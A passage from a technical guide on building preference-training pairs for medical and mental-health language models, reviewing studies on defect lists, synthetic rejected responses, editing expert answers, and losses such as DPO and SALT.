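3. Start with a pilot of 1,000 to 5,000 pairs. Lee and colleagues saw gains from as few as 1,000 selected pairs, and the clinical gains came from fewer than 5,000 examples. From the same SFT model, train one copy with DPO on these pairs, a second with more SFT on the same chosen responses, and a third with DPO on cheap rejected responses, such as a small model's answers. Give each the same amount of tuning.
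4. Build the full dataset only if the first copy makes the targeted error less often than both of the others, without getting worse elsewhere.

Computing for such a pilot costs little. On a single GPU, 1,000 steps of training on clinical summaries took Savage and colleagues about 50 minutes with SFT and 160 with DPO. Paying experts to read the answers will probably cost much more.

A developer with no particular error in mind has reason to try pairs in one case, when further SFT on the expert responses makes the model worse even though experts still prefer those responses to the model's own. The Olmo team was in much the same position. Contrasting the expert responses with clearly poorer answers may recover some of the expert responses' value.

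## Choosing which failures to represent

A pilot can target a single defect that remains after SFT, but a full dataset usually has to cover several. The developer therefore needs a list of defects before generating any rejected responses. Each entry should name a defect, give an example, and define it precisely enough for two experts to identify it in the same answers. The list can also guide checks of the rejected responses and tests of the trained model, so a defect missing from it may go unnoticed at every stage.

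### Where the list can come from

Most professions have written down what their members must not do. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026), for example, takes its test scenarios from a Chinese specification for evaluating counsellors, a set of clinical guidelines and a trial ethics code for psychological services. Guidelines also help identify faults that depend on the patient. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) uses them to list harmful responses by condition, such as colluding with delusions in psychosis or encouraging avoidance in anxiety. Telling a frightened person to stay away from what scares them can sound kind, so a developer without clinical training might mistake it for a good answer.

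However, this literature is mostly about people. An ethics code may include record-keeping rules that a single model reply cannot break, yet not mention inventing references. The literature also doesn't show how often a model commits each fault.

Reading the model's own answers fills that gap. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) added preference training because the SFT model still made subtle errors, such as wrong coefficients and unit conversions, in the short programs it wrote for medical calculations. However, rare errors may not turn up. If an error occurs in a fraction $p$ of answers, the probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ answers is $1-(1-p)^n$. An expert who reads 100 answers has a 37% chance of missing an error that occurs once in 100. For a 95% chance of seeing an error, experts must read about $3/p$ answers, or 3,000 if it occurs once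 in 1,000. Readers also tend to overlook what an answer leaves out.

Experts can describe dangers that no sample contains. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) worked with practitioners on a list of 15 ethical risks. According to Brown University's *New study* (2025), these include mishandling a crisis, reinforcing a user's negative beliefs and creating a false sense of empathy. False empathy is a fault largely because the counsellor is a machine, so a code of ethics written for human counsellors could easily miss it. Experts are less reliable about which failures are common, and those who have read little model output may list their students' mistakes instead.

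Combining language models with expert reviewers works better than relying on either alone. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. They prompted eight language models for both appropriate and inappropriate recommendations, which gave 17,278 options, and condensed these to 4,249. Three physicians then rated how much good or harm each option would do. Using eight models gave the physicians a wide range of options to judge, but a harmful option that none of the models produced would still be missing.

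Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) took the opposite route for emotional support in *DecoupledESC*. They drew on three psychologists and the therapy literature to define five errors, including advising before acknowledging the person's feelings and replying with stock phrases. They looked for these errors in a set of failed conversations between people and in the output of their own SFT models. The model outputs that contained an error became rejected responses, so these are natural failures that the researchers sorted using their list. One of the five errors, misreading the person's emotion, does not appear in the training pairs.

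### The 11 harmful strategies in COPES

*Aligning with Lived Experience* takes its list of failures from the literature alone. The researchers collected posts written between 2011 and 2021 in 55 mental health communities on Reddit, and used GPT-4.1 to select those seeking peer support. Of the 4,455 remaining posts, 3,118 were used for training and 668 for testing. For the chosen response, GPT-4.1 merged the comments on a post into one reply, with instructions not to add its own advice or reveal that it was summarising.

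Since downvoted comments had proved unreliable as rejected responses, the team turned to research on harmful support and drew up 11 strategies for GPT-4.1 to imitate. Six of them, with the paper's own examples, are:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotion invalidation | "You're overreacting. It's not that serious." |
| Problematic control | "Just do this and stop thinking about it." |
| Misguided positivity | "Everything happens for a reason, just stay positive." |
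| Unsolicited advice | "You should just quit your job and move on." |
| Trivialisation | "Other people have it way worse than you." |
| Stereotyping | "People like you are always like this." |

The other five are social undermining, shifting the conversation to oneself, moralising, treating the person as incompetent, and using spiritual beliefs to dismiss distress.

The research behind the list describes how people hurt each other, and includes studies of people with rheumatoid arthritis and of unemployed people in close relationships. Some of the faults carry over to a chatbot, such as misguided positivity, which a current assistant could well offer. But it would rarely tell a user that "people like you are always like this", so it would probably learn little from pairs built on that fault. Unsolicited advice is an odd fit for the training posts because GPT-4.1 labelled about two thirds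 of them as social coping, a category that includes asking others for advice.

The generation prompt further blurs the distinctions between strategies. It assigned GPT-4.1 one strategy per post, but also instructed it to play a user who gives "unhelpful, illogical, and non-actionable advice", with at least three such suggestions. Every rejected response therefore has these same defects, whichever strategy it follows. A model could learn to distinguish preferred from rejected responses by whether the advice is usable, without learning anything about moralising or stereotyping. However, GPT-4.1 wrote both responses at similar length and with varied openings, which removes some obvious shortcuts.

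The researchers trained three models of about 4 billion parameters, first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO on the pairs. Their main metric, strategy alignment, is the share of a reply's recommendations that closely resemble one in the chosen responses to similar posts.

| Model | Untrained on COPES | SFT | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B Instruct | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
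| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MediPhi-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

SFT produced almost all of the gain. DPO changed the averages by at most 0.01, which is less than the standard error of each average (about 0.012, given a standard deviation of about 0.32 over 668 posts).

DPO did change the models' topical similarity, which the researchers measured by comparing the topics of each reply with those of the chosen response to the same post. After DPO, all three models had lower similarity than before training. The largest drop in the study was Gemma's on posts about trauma and abuse, where similarity was 32.5% below that of the original model, compared with 3.4% below after SFT. Yet on the same posts, DPO increased Gemma's gain in strategy alignment from 90% to 103%. This is probably because the replies became more generic. A reply scores well on strategy alignment if its advice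 suits any of up to ten similar posts, whereas the topic measure uses only the chosen response to that post. The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers fitted a separate topic model for each version, so the scales may differ.

These results show very little about the effect of the rejected responses. The scores for strategy, topic and tone all rise with similarity to the chosen response, and none measures how often a model invalidates, moralises or trivialises. The scores could be the same whether DPO halved those faults or left them unchanged. The results also include no comparison with other kinds of rejected responses.

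A direct test is to count the listed faults before and after training. Zhang and colleagues did this using a language model given examples labelled by psychologists. After DPO, 27% of replies had none of the errors, about 7 percentage points more than after ordinary SFT. They had also split the task between two models, one to choose a support strategy and one to write the reply, so DPO may not account for all of the improvement.

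### Setting the proportions

Suppose pharmacists find four kinds of error in a model's answers to patients and rate the severity of each, and the budget covers 1,000 pairs. The invented figures below show how different weightings would divide the pairs among the four kinds of error.

| Error | Share of errors | Severity | Pairs by frequency | Equal | Pairs by severity | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
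| Refers the patient elsewhere without answering | 60% | 1 | 600 | 250 | 9 | 242 |
| Leaves out a common side effect | 30% | 3 | 300 | 250 | 28 | 364 |
| Gives wrong advice on a missed dose | 9.5% | 5 | 95 | 250 | 46 | 192 |
| Calls a dangerous drug combination safe | 0.5% | 100 | 5 | 250 | 917 | 202 |

Frequency weighting gives the most dangerous error five pairs. If the developer holds back a fifth of the data for testing, four pairs remain for training, and they can cover at most four drug combinations. Natural failures occur in roughly these proportions. Synthetic negatives have a clear advantage here because a developer can produce as many examples of a rare error as training needs.

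Weighting by severity alone goes too far the other way. In 917 of the 1,000 pairs, the answer that warns the patient is preferred to the one that reassures, so the model may learn to warn against every combination. Multiplying frequency by severity gives a more sensible split, but it depends heavily on the severity scores. If the pharmacists had rated the dangerous combination at 20 instead of 100, it would get 48 pairs instead of 202. Equal weighting needs no estimates, but it depends on how finely the list divides the faults. In the COPES list, emotion invalidation and trivialisation are so similar that equal weights would in effect count the same fault twice.

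A reasonable compromise is to guarantee each severe error a minimum number of pairs and divide the rest in proportion to frequency. With 100 pairs reserved for dangerous combinations, the other errors get 543, 271 and 86. The figure of 100 is a judgement. The reserved pairs should cover many different drugs. In some further pairs, the rejected answer should warn against a harmless combination, so that the model does not learn to prefer warnings in every case.

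The severity ratings need care. Wu and colleagues used a scale from 1, meaning that taking the action could do severe harm, to 9, meaning that omitting it could, so both ends are severe. They counted a harm as severe only if all three physicians did. That rule suits grading models, where one alarmist rater could distort the scores. For a list of failures to train against, a single "severe" rating is a good reason to discuss the item before downgrading it.

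Averaging scores across criteria can also hide a severe fault. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) had GPT-4o score counselling replies from 1 to 5 on seven principles, one of which is avoiding harmful language. They averaged the seven scores and kept only training pairs whose averages differed by at least 1. A reply with the lowest score for avoiding harmful language and full marks on the other six principles averages 4.43, only 0.57 below a perfect reply, so the two would not form a training pair. A harmful reply would usually lose marks for empathy as well, but a separate rule for severe faults would be safer.

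There is little direct evidence on which proportions work best. The closest experiment is in *SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model insert errors into good answers and then trained the model with KTO, a relative of DPO that does not need matched pairs. Its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 64.3 to 68.5 when the error type was left unspecified. Specifying one type (faulty logic, incorrect facts or calculations, or fabrication) gave between 68.3 and 69.9, and equal mixes of two or three types gave between 68.6 and 70.7. Specifying the type therefore added at most about 2 points to the 4 gained from unspecified errors.

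The type of error mattered more on individual tests. On TruthfulQA, dispreferred responses containing fabricated content raised the score from 42.4 to 60.8, while those with unspecified errors raised it to 55.6. The mixes all used error types in equal proportions, so the experiment does not test weighting by frequency or severity. Rao and colleagues also compared levels from "minor" to "critical", but these describe how much of the text is wrong, so one wrong dose in an otherwise perfect answer would count as minor.

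A developer can multiply the loss of each pair by a weight instead of changing the number of pairs. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* gives more weight to pairs whose two responses the current model barely distinguishes. Weighting pairs by the severity of the failure would be just as easy, but a weight of 40 on five pairs only increases the influence of the same five examples.

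### Defects of omission

In medicine, bad answers more often leave out something necessary than say something they should not. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Some of these omissions may be artefacts of the grading, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it.

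Other studies had similar results. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from a study of clinical notes and found omissions at a rate of 3.45% and hallucinations at 1.47%. A pilot study reviewed in *Beyond accuracy and time saved* found omissions in 18% of 356 AI-drafted notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In *IatroBench* (2026), a test built to detect omissions, average harm from omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across six models, while harm from what the models did say averaged at most 0.61.

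The strategies in the COPES list mostly describe hurtful things to say. None covers failing to respond to signs of suicidal intent, even though one of the 55 communities is r/SuicideWatch. A supportive, sensible reply that overlooks such a sign could be the most dangerous failure in the domain.

An omission also takes more work to define. "Incomplete answer" is too vague, because every answer leaves something out. A usable entry states when the information is required, such as "does not mention bleeding when a patient on warfarin asks about ibuprofen". A rejected response with an omission may contain no bad sentences, so DPO will push down the probability of good ones. Keeping the rest of the text identical to the chosen response largely solves this, because the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly on the shared text before the missing warning and approximately on the shared text after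 it. However, the rejected response will be shorter, so if most of the pairs concern omissions, the model may simply learn to write more.

### When experts disagree about what is a fault

Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models on eight factors, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. The correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 count as poor. The measure falls when the replies are of similar quality, which may partly explain the low values.

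It cannot explain the ratings for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states an AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague had scored 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. More calibration would probably not have resolved the difference in scores, because the two disagreed about what a good reply should do.

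The physicians in *First, do NOHARM* agreed much more often. For clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, their ratings fell within a three-point band on the nine-point scale 95.5% of the time. This is a looser test of agreement, but the physicians were also judging concrete actions, such as ordering a particular blood test. A list of defects also benefits from being concrete. Two psychiatrists may never agree on whether a reply has "poor boundaries", but they can agree on whether it states that it comes from an AI, and then discuss whether it should state this.

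Professionals and peers can also have different standards. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts criticised replies that peer supporters had chosen to send to a simulated client. One expert asked whether a supporter was real or had been told to distract the client. The chosen responses in COPES follow peers' standards, so a clinician might well label some of them as rejected.

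Putting both opinions into the training data pushes the model towards the majority view rather than a compromise. Suppose two of three experts prefer replies with the reminder, so two thirds of the pairs favour it and one third favour its absence. The DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 2/3$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios. This gives $\Delta = (\log 2)/\beta$, so training multiplies the odds of the reminder by $2^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is a factor of 1,024, and a model that started at even odds would include the reminder 99.9% of the time. Real training stops well short of this, but it moves in the same direction. If the experts were evenly split, the pairs would cancel out and the model would include the reminder as often as before.

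It is therefore better to leave a contested fault out of the pairs until someone responsible for the system has decided how to treat it, and then to apply that decision in every pair. Some disputes can be settled without training. For example, a clinic that wants the reminder can ask for it in the model's instructions and remove it later without retraining.

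## Damaging an expert response to make the rejected one

A developer can make a rejected response by introducing one defect from a list into a copy of the expert response. A language model makes the edit and is also given the document that the expert worked from, such as the clinical note behind a discharge summary. Everything outside the edit stays as the expert wrote it, so the two responses have the same style and nearly the same length.

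### The editing procedure

1. Give the editing model the source document, the expert response and one entry from the list of defects.
2. Have it list its edits before it writes anything. Each edit omits something from the expert response or adds something to it. A substitution is an omission followed by an addition.
3. Have it apply the edits and copy the rest word for word, within a limit on length.
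4. Compare the two texts with a program, and redo any pair with changes that are not on the list.

The last step matters because editing models make changes they don't list. *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports an early trial in which ChatGPT left about 14% of its edits off its list.

Here is an invented pair for a discharge summary:

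| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Clinical note (extract) | Clot in the lung, confirmed by chest scan on Monday morning. Started warfarin. Has been taking ibuprofen for back pain; stopped because of bleeding risk. |
| Expert response (chosen) | You came in with a blood clot in your lung. Take warfarin 5 mg every evening. **Do not take ibuprofen for your back pain.** Have a blood test on Friday to check your dose. |
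| Listed edits | Omit the ibuprofen warning. Add the date of the scan. |
| Edited copy (rejected) | You came in with a blood clot in your lung. Take warfarin 5 mg every evening. **You had a chest scan on Monday morning.** Have a blood test on Friday to check your dose. |

The edited copy omits the warning but contains no false statement. The sentence about the scan replaces the warning to keep the two responses similar in length, so that the model cannot learn simply to prefer longer answers. Training also makes the model less likely to produce this filler, so the filler should vary from pair to pair. To introduce a false statement instead of an omission, the editor could change "Do not" to "You may".

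Editing also removes most shortcut features: if the expert used bullet points, so does the edited copy.

### An early test on discharge summaries

Mishra and colleagues tested the method in SYNFAC-EDIT (2024), with models that are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edited the summaries, using a prompt that required equal numbers of additions and omissions and allowed at most five extra words. The researchers then trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion) on the pairs, with 5,000 examples for training and 128 for testing. The notes and discharge instructions came from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised hospital records.

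The prompt asked for omissions of information necessary for diagnosis or treatment and additions of unnecessary information from the note. It did not ask for false statements, although the paper calls the edited copies "hallucinated". In one published example, GPT-4 deleted shortness of breath and palpitations from the symptoms for which the patient should see a doctor, and added three technical terms from the note. A doctor judged both omissions harmful and all three additions harmless. GPT-3.5 made nine edits to the same summary, seven of which only inserted "please" or "and".

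One doctor and two medical students rated the edits to a sample of ten summaries:

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit instructions judged to create a hallucination | 54% | 33% |
| The same, omissions only | 72% | 71% |
| The same, additions only | 35% | 19% |
| Damaged summary preferred to the expert's | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| Similarity of the two summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.84 | 0.52 |

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, relative to their lengths. The invented pair above shares 26 of 34 words and scores 0.76.

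The raters rarely preferred the damaged summary, even though many edits did no harm, because a single harmful edit can spoil a summary. If edits succeeded independently, five edits with a 54% chance each of doing harm would all fail only 2% of the time, and nine edits with a 33% chance each would all fail 3% of the time. The preference figure of 6.67% is very rough, because with three raters and ten summaries it represents 2 judgements out of 30. The raters hardly agreed on which of GPT-4's edits did harm, with a kappa of 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much better on which summary they preferred (0.73). The labels were therefore probably right for most pairs, but training also discouraged many harmless changes.

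The table below compares the trained Llama 2 models. ROUGE-L, scored here from 0 to 100, compares the model's summary with the expert's, and the next column measures their overlap in medical terms. For the last column, two medical students reviewed 50 summaries for factual accuracy and had to pick a winner each time.

| Training of Llama 2 | ROUGE-L | Medical terms (F1) | Factuality, rated by GPT-4 (1 to 10) | Wins against SFT |
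|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.03 | 35.47 | 6.48 | |
| DPO, GPT-3.5 edits | 38.15 | 36.30 | 6.61 | 60% |
| SALT, GPT-3.5 edits | 38.32 | 36.85 | 6.54 | 56% |
| DPO, GPT-4 edits | 40.47 | 36.82 | 6.71 | 60% |
| SALT, GPT-4 edits | 40.50 | 37.51 | 6.82 | 74% |

SALT is an alternative to DPO that works on individual words. With 50 comparisons, a win rate of 60% is weak evidence, because a fair coin would do at least as well about one time in ten, but the coin would reach 74% less than once in a thousand. GPT-2 improved more, with win rates of 78% for DPO and 72% for SALT on GPT-4's edits.

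The most informative comparison is between the two editors, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, because only the rejected responses differed. With DPO, GPT-4's edits raised ROUGE-L by 2.44 points and GPT-3.5's by 0.12. The rejected responses seem to have made a difference, at least on this measure, although the students' judgements of the two DPO models do not show it. GPT-4's edits were more often harmful and also closer to the original text, so it is unclear which property helped.

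### A loss for pairs that share most of their words

When the two responses in a pair are nearly identical, DPO trains the shared words little because its updates to them nearly cancel. SALT (sequence alignment (un)likelihood training) avoids this by treating shared and changed words differently. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) developed SALT in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* for model-drafted clinical notes that doctors or scribes had corrected.

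An alignment algorithm first matches the two texts word by word. In the paper's example, the draft is "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the correction is "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The words "patient" and "aspirin" are shared. The draft alone has "takes", "one" and "daily", and the correction alone has "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take". The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SALT}} = -\alpha_1\!\!\sum_{\text{shared}}\!\log p_t \;-\; \alpha_2\!\!\!\sum_{\text{chosen only}}\!\!\log p_t \;-\; \alpha_3\!\!\!\sum_{\text{rejected only}}\!\!\log(1-p_t)$$

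where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to a token after the prompt and the preceding tokens, and the weights $\alpha$ are set by hand. The first two sums are ordinary SFT, and the third penalises the model for expecting the words that the correction removed. (In both papers, one term of the printed formula would push in the wrong direction, so this version follows their descriptions in words.)

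SALT also penalises unlikely errors less than DPO does. The third sum lowers an unwanted token's raw score (its score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to its probability $p_t$, so a token at 0.6 is pushed down sixty times as hard as one at 0.01. In DPO the push is proportional to $1 - p_t$, so the less likely token is pushed down harder. SALT therefore barely penalises a mistake that an editor plants but the model would never make.

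SALT handles omissions less well. If the editor cuts the ibuprofen warning and adds nothing, the rejected response has no unique words for the loss to penalise. Yao's version also rewards the words that both responses share, as they appear in the rejected one, which makes the model slightly more likely to go straight from the warfarin dose to the blood test. Setting the weight on that reward to zero removes the problem, but leaves little more than SFT on the expert response.

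Yao and colleagues report that SALT beat DPO on real edits. Its advantage is less consistent in SYNFAC-EDIT. The two methods had almost the same ROUGE-L on Llama 2, and DPO had the higher win rate on GPT-2. SALT also depends on a clean alignment between the original and edited text, but GPT-3.5 tended to rewrite whole sentences. GPT-2 trained with SALT on those edits won only 44% of its comparisons with SFT.

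### Correcting a weak summary instead

Mishra and colleagues also ran the procedure in reverse. A small fine-tuned model wrote the rejected summary, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 corrected it to make the chosen one. Llama 2 did worse when trained on these pairs than with SFT, which scored 38.03 on ROUGE-L. DPO scored 34.92 with GPT-4's corrections and 36.48 with GPT-3.5's, while SALT scored 34.70 and 34.87, respectively.

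This experiment doesn't show that synthetic negatives work better than natural failures, because it changed both sides of each pair. The rejected responses were natural failures, and the chosen responses were corrected versions of a weak model's summaries instead of expert summaries. The corrections may not have improved the summaries. Raters preferred GPT-4's corrected version only 27% of the time and GPT-3.5's 33% of the time. If the ten rated summaries were typical, most of the pairs had their labels reversed.

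The prompt probably caused much of this. It required as many omissions as additions, so the editor had to cut something even from a summary that contained nothing superfluous. In one example, GPT-4 usefully added the patient's operation, but deleted the advice to keep creams and lotions off the wound. GPT-3.5 deleted the advice not to drive for a month. The raters found about half of GPT-4's additions helpful, but only 12% of its omissions.

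GPT-2 did improve on the same kind of data, winning 72% of its comparisons with SFT after DPO on GPT-4's corrections. Mishra and colleagues suggest that corrections to a small model's summaries were too simple to help Llama 2. The corrected summaries may also have been better than GPT-2's own but worse than Llama 2's. A clean test would use the expert summaries as the chosen responses and pair them once with damaged copies and once with the weak model's summaries.

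More recent prompts for correcting summaries give the editor more help. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), the editor receives a draft with possible problems marked, along with instructions to restore important information the draft leaves out.

### Removing invented references to earlier scans

Radiologists often compare a chest X-ray with the patient's previous one and write, for example, that an opacity has increased. A model trained on such reports learns to describe changes even when it is given only one image. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, used editing to suppress this, but they edited the chosen response instead of the rejected one. The rejected response is the radiologist's original report, and the chosen one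 is a copy from which GPT-4 has removed the comparisons. The original is a good report, but an unsuitable example for a system that is not given the earlier scan.

GPT-4 edited each report line by line. It kept lines that made no comparison with an earlier scan. It rewrote comparisons that also described the current image, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". It dropped lines such as "Heart size is stable", which have no definite meaning without the earlier scan. This gave 19,806 pairs.

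The researchers also tried a weighted form of DPO that multiplies the log-probabilities of the unaffected lines by a factor $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives standard DPO, and setting $\gamma = 0$ removes those log-probabilities from the loss.

| Further training | Lines per report mentioning an earlier scan | Reports with such a line | RadCliQ on cleaned reports (lower is better) | Reports with a major error, rated by experts |
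|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 52% | 1.38 | 64% |
| SFT on the cleaned reports | 1.28 | 56% | 1.00 | 61% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.42 | 27% | 1.28 | 64% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.28 | 21% | 1.36 | 85% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.39 | 25% | 1.32 | 70% |

RadCliQ is an automatic measure designed to match radiologists' opinions of a report. The last column covers only 33 studies, so small differences in it mean little. Ignoring the unaffected lines changed the results only slightly, as one would expect if the training updates from the preferred and rejected responses nearly cancel on the text they share. The intermediate setting removed the most references but had the most reports with major errors.

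SFT on the cleaned reports hardly reduced the references, and Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the DPO loss was necessary. But GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references from those reports. By the paper's counts, 23,169 lines with a reference remained, or 1.17 per report. The SFT model's 1.28 is close to that, so it may have reproduced the rate in its training data. SFT on properly cleaned reports might have worked much better.

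DPO could go well below 1.17 because the chosen report nearly always had fewer references than the rejected one, even when it still contained some. This is an advantage when the editing is imperfect. But SFT improved clinical accuracy more than any version of DPO did. The study did not test DPO after SFT, which might have combined the two benefits.

### Planting errors in descriptions of medical images

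When the prompt includes an image, a developer can damage the image as well as the text. In *MMedPO*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2024) did both with LLaVA-Med 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about medical images. For the text, they sampled several answers from the model and had GPT-4o pick the one that most contradicted the reference answer. GPT-4o wrote a false answer only if none of the samples was wrong enough. The rejected texts therefore mix natural failures with synthetic negatives.

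To damage the images, a program located the diseased region and covered it with noise. Both sides of the pair have the same reference text, but the rejected side has the damaged image. A model that relies on the image should assign a lower probability to a description of a lesion once the lesion is hidden.

Zhu and colleagues argue that absurd errors, such as a gallstone in the lung, are too easy to reject. They had several medical language models score the rejected texts for clinical relevance and gave higher-scoring pairs more weight in the loss. On the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions of SLAKE, a test about medical images, SFT alone scored 65.6%, SFT followed by ordinary DPO 69.5%, and SFT followed by the full method 75.2%. On VQA-RAD, a similar test, the scores were 64.3%, 64.3% and 67.6%, respectively.

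It is hard to say how much the written errors contributed. Without the weights, training on the damaged images alone averaged 60.6 on SLAKE, against 55.7 for the rejected texts alone. The gap was wider for chest X-ray reports (19.3 against 11.0), though the measures used there are based on overlap in wording rather than medical accuracy. The results for the texts do not separate the errors GPT-4o invented from the model's own mistakes.

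### Editing the model's answer instead of the expert's

When the rejected response is a damaged copy of the expert's, both are in the expert's style, which may be unlike anything the model writes. In 2026, two groups kept the minimal edit but applied it to responses in the model's own wording.

Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, start with an answer from the model in training. If it has a medical error, an editor corrects only the wrong words, and the corrected version becomes the chosen response. If the answer is right, it becomes the chosen response, and the editor plants a plausible error in a copy. The researchers compared three ways of building pairs, each with three losses, on a 7-billion-parameter medical model. These are the scores on SLAKE:

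| Pairs | DPO | MMedPO's loss | New loss (FIRE-MPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses in the style of the reference | 62.0 | 63.0 | 63.8 |
| Built as in MMedPO | 63.4 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| Both responses in the style of the model | 64.3 | 66.3 | 68.1 |

Damaging an expert response produces pairs like those in the top row. Pairs in the model's style led to scores 2.3 points higher with DPO and 4.3 points higher with the new loss. This result comes from only one model on one test, but it suggests that a developer who mainly wants correct answers should consider editing the model's response instead. A developer who also wants the expert's manner would have to teach it separately, for example with SFT.

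When the chosen response was the reference and the rejected one was the model's unedited answer, DPO taught the model to copy the length of the references. The model got better at telling chosen from rejected responses without becoming more accurate about the images.

The new loss counts only the words that differ between the two responses. Sarkar and Etemad had done the same in 2025 with RRPO, which keeps the reference response as the chosen one and makes the rejected one follow its template. In the 2026 tests on the same medical model, DPO averaged 64.5 across all measures, RRPO 68.2 and FIRE-MPO 69.7. Training on so few words requires a limit on how much the rest of the model changes, so FIRE-MPO penalises moving away from the reference model at each token. Without this penalty, the accuracy score for X-ray reports fell from 80.7 to 58.4.

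In *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a program to compare the model's report with the radiologist's and list the findings that are missing, invented or contradicted. GPT-4o uses the list to write a report with the radiologist's findings in the model's phrasing. This is the chosen response, and the model's original report is the rejected one. Using the radiologist's own text as the chosen response slightly increased word overlap with the reference reports but lowered clinical accuracy.

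Training on GPT-4o's rewrites improved the model's F1 score only when GPT-4o had the list of discrepancies. The score, for identifying 14 kinds of finding on chest X-rays, started at 0.627. It rose to 0.645 with the list and fell to 0.615 without it.

### Errors that the editor does not think of

An editor can introduce only the errors it comes up with or finds on the developer's list, and the model in training may make different ones. For example, deleting palpitations from a list of warning signs is of little use if the model always mentions that symptom.

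Hu and colleagues deal with part of this problem by taking the errors from the model being trained. They look for findings that the model got right while spreading its probability over several possible words. They replace each of these findings with the model's second most likely candidate and check the result against a database of medical relations to keep it plausible. Training on these pairs alone raised the F1 score from 0.627 to 0.640, nearly as much as training on the model's actual errors. Using both kinds of pair gave 0.654. All of these runs also included matching images for the rejected reports, so the gains do not come from the text alone.

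This works for a wrong word but not for a missing warning, because text the model never wrote contains no uncertain words. To find omissions, a developer still has to read the model's answers and compare them with what an expert would have included.

The expert response may also be incomplete. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) observes that radiologists' reports systematically omit findings that are visible in the image. If an editor adds one of these findings as a supposed error, the rejected response becomes the more complete report. The paper changes the loss so that it no longer treats every preference label as correct. When the expert text is known to be incomplete, a simpler precaution is to plant errors only by contradicting or removing something the expert wrote.

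## Generating a poor response from scratch

Editing works well on a text long enough to lose one sentence. A tutor's question to a student may be only ten words long, so adding a defect means rewriting it. Other faults, such as a dismissive tone, affect the whole reply. In these cases a model can write the rejected response from scratch, but the result may differ from the chosen response in wording, length and structure as well as in the intended defect. How much it differs depends on how the developer gets the model to write a poor response.

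### Asking for a named defect

The most direct method is to describe a defect and ask a model for a response that has it, as the developers of COPES did with their harmful strategies. *Improving Socratic Question Generation using Data Augmentation and Preference Optimization* (Ashok Kumar and Lan, 2024) applied this method to a system meant to help beginners debug their programs by asking Socratic questions, which lead students to the bug without pointing it out.

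The chosen responses come from an existing dataset of conversations about 38 programming problems and more than 50 bugs. For each instructor turn, the dataset gives several suitable questions. In earlier tests on this dataset, GPT models produced four kinds of invalid question. Irrelevant questions draw attention away from the bug, repeated questions have already come up, direct questions reveal the bug, and premature questions suggest a fix before the student has found the bug.

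Ashok Kumar and Lan produced the rejected responses as follows:

1. They gave GPT-4 the four definitions and an example of each.
2. At every instructor turn, GPT-4 wrote one question of each kind, explaining its reasoning before each question.
3. In a second pass, GPT-4 sorted the questions into six classes: the four kinds, "good" for acceptable questions, and "incorrect" for those unrelated to the problem.
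4. They discarded the good and incorrect questions and paired each remaining one with the instructors' questions for the same turn.

GPT-4 had been asked to write bad questions, but in the second pass it classed 27% of them as good and 1% as incorrect. The remaining 72% were kept, which left 2,500 pairs.

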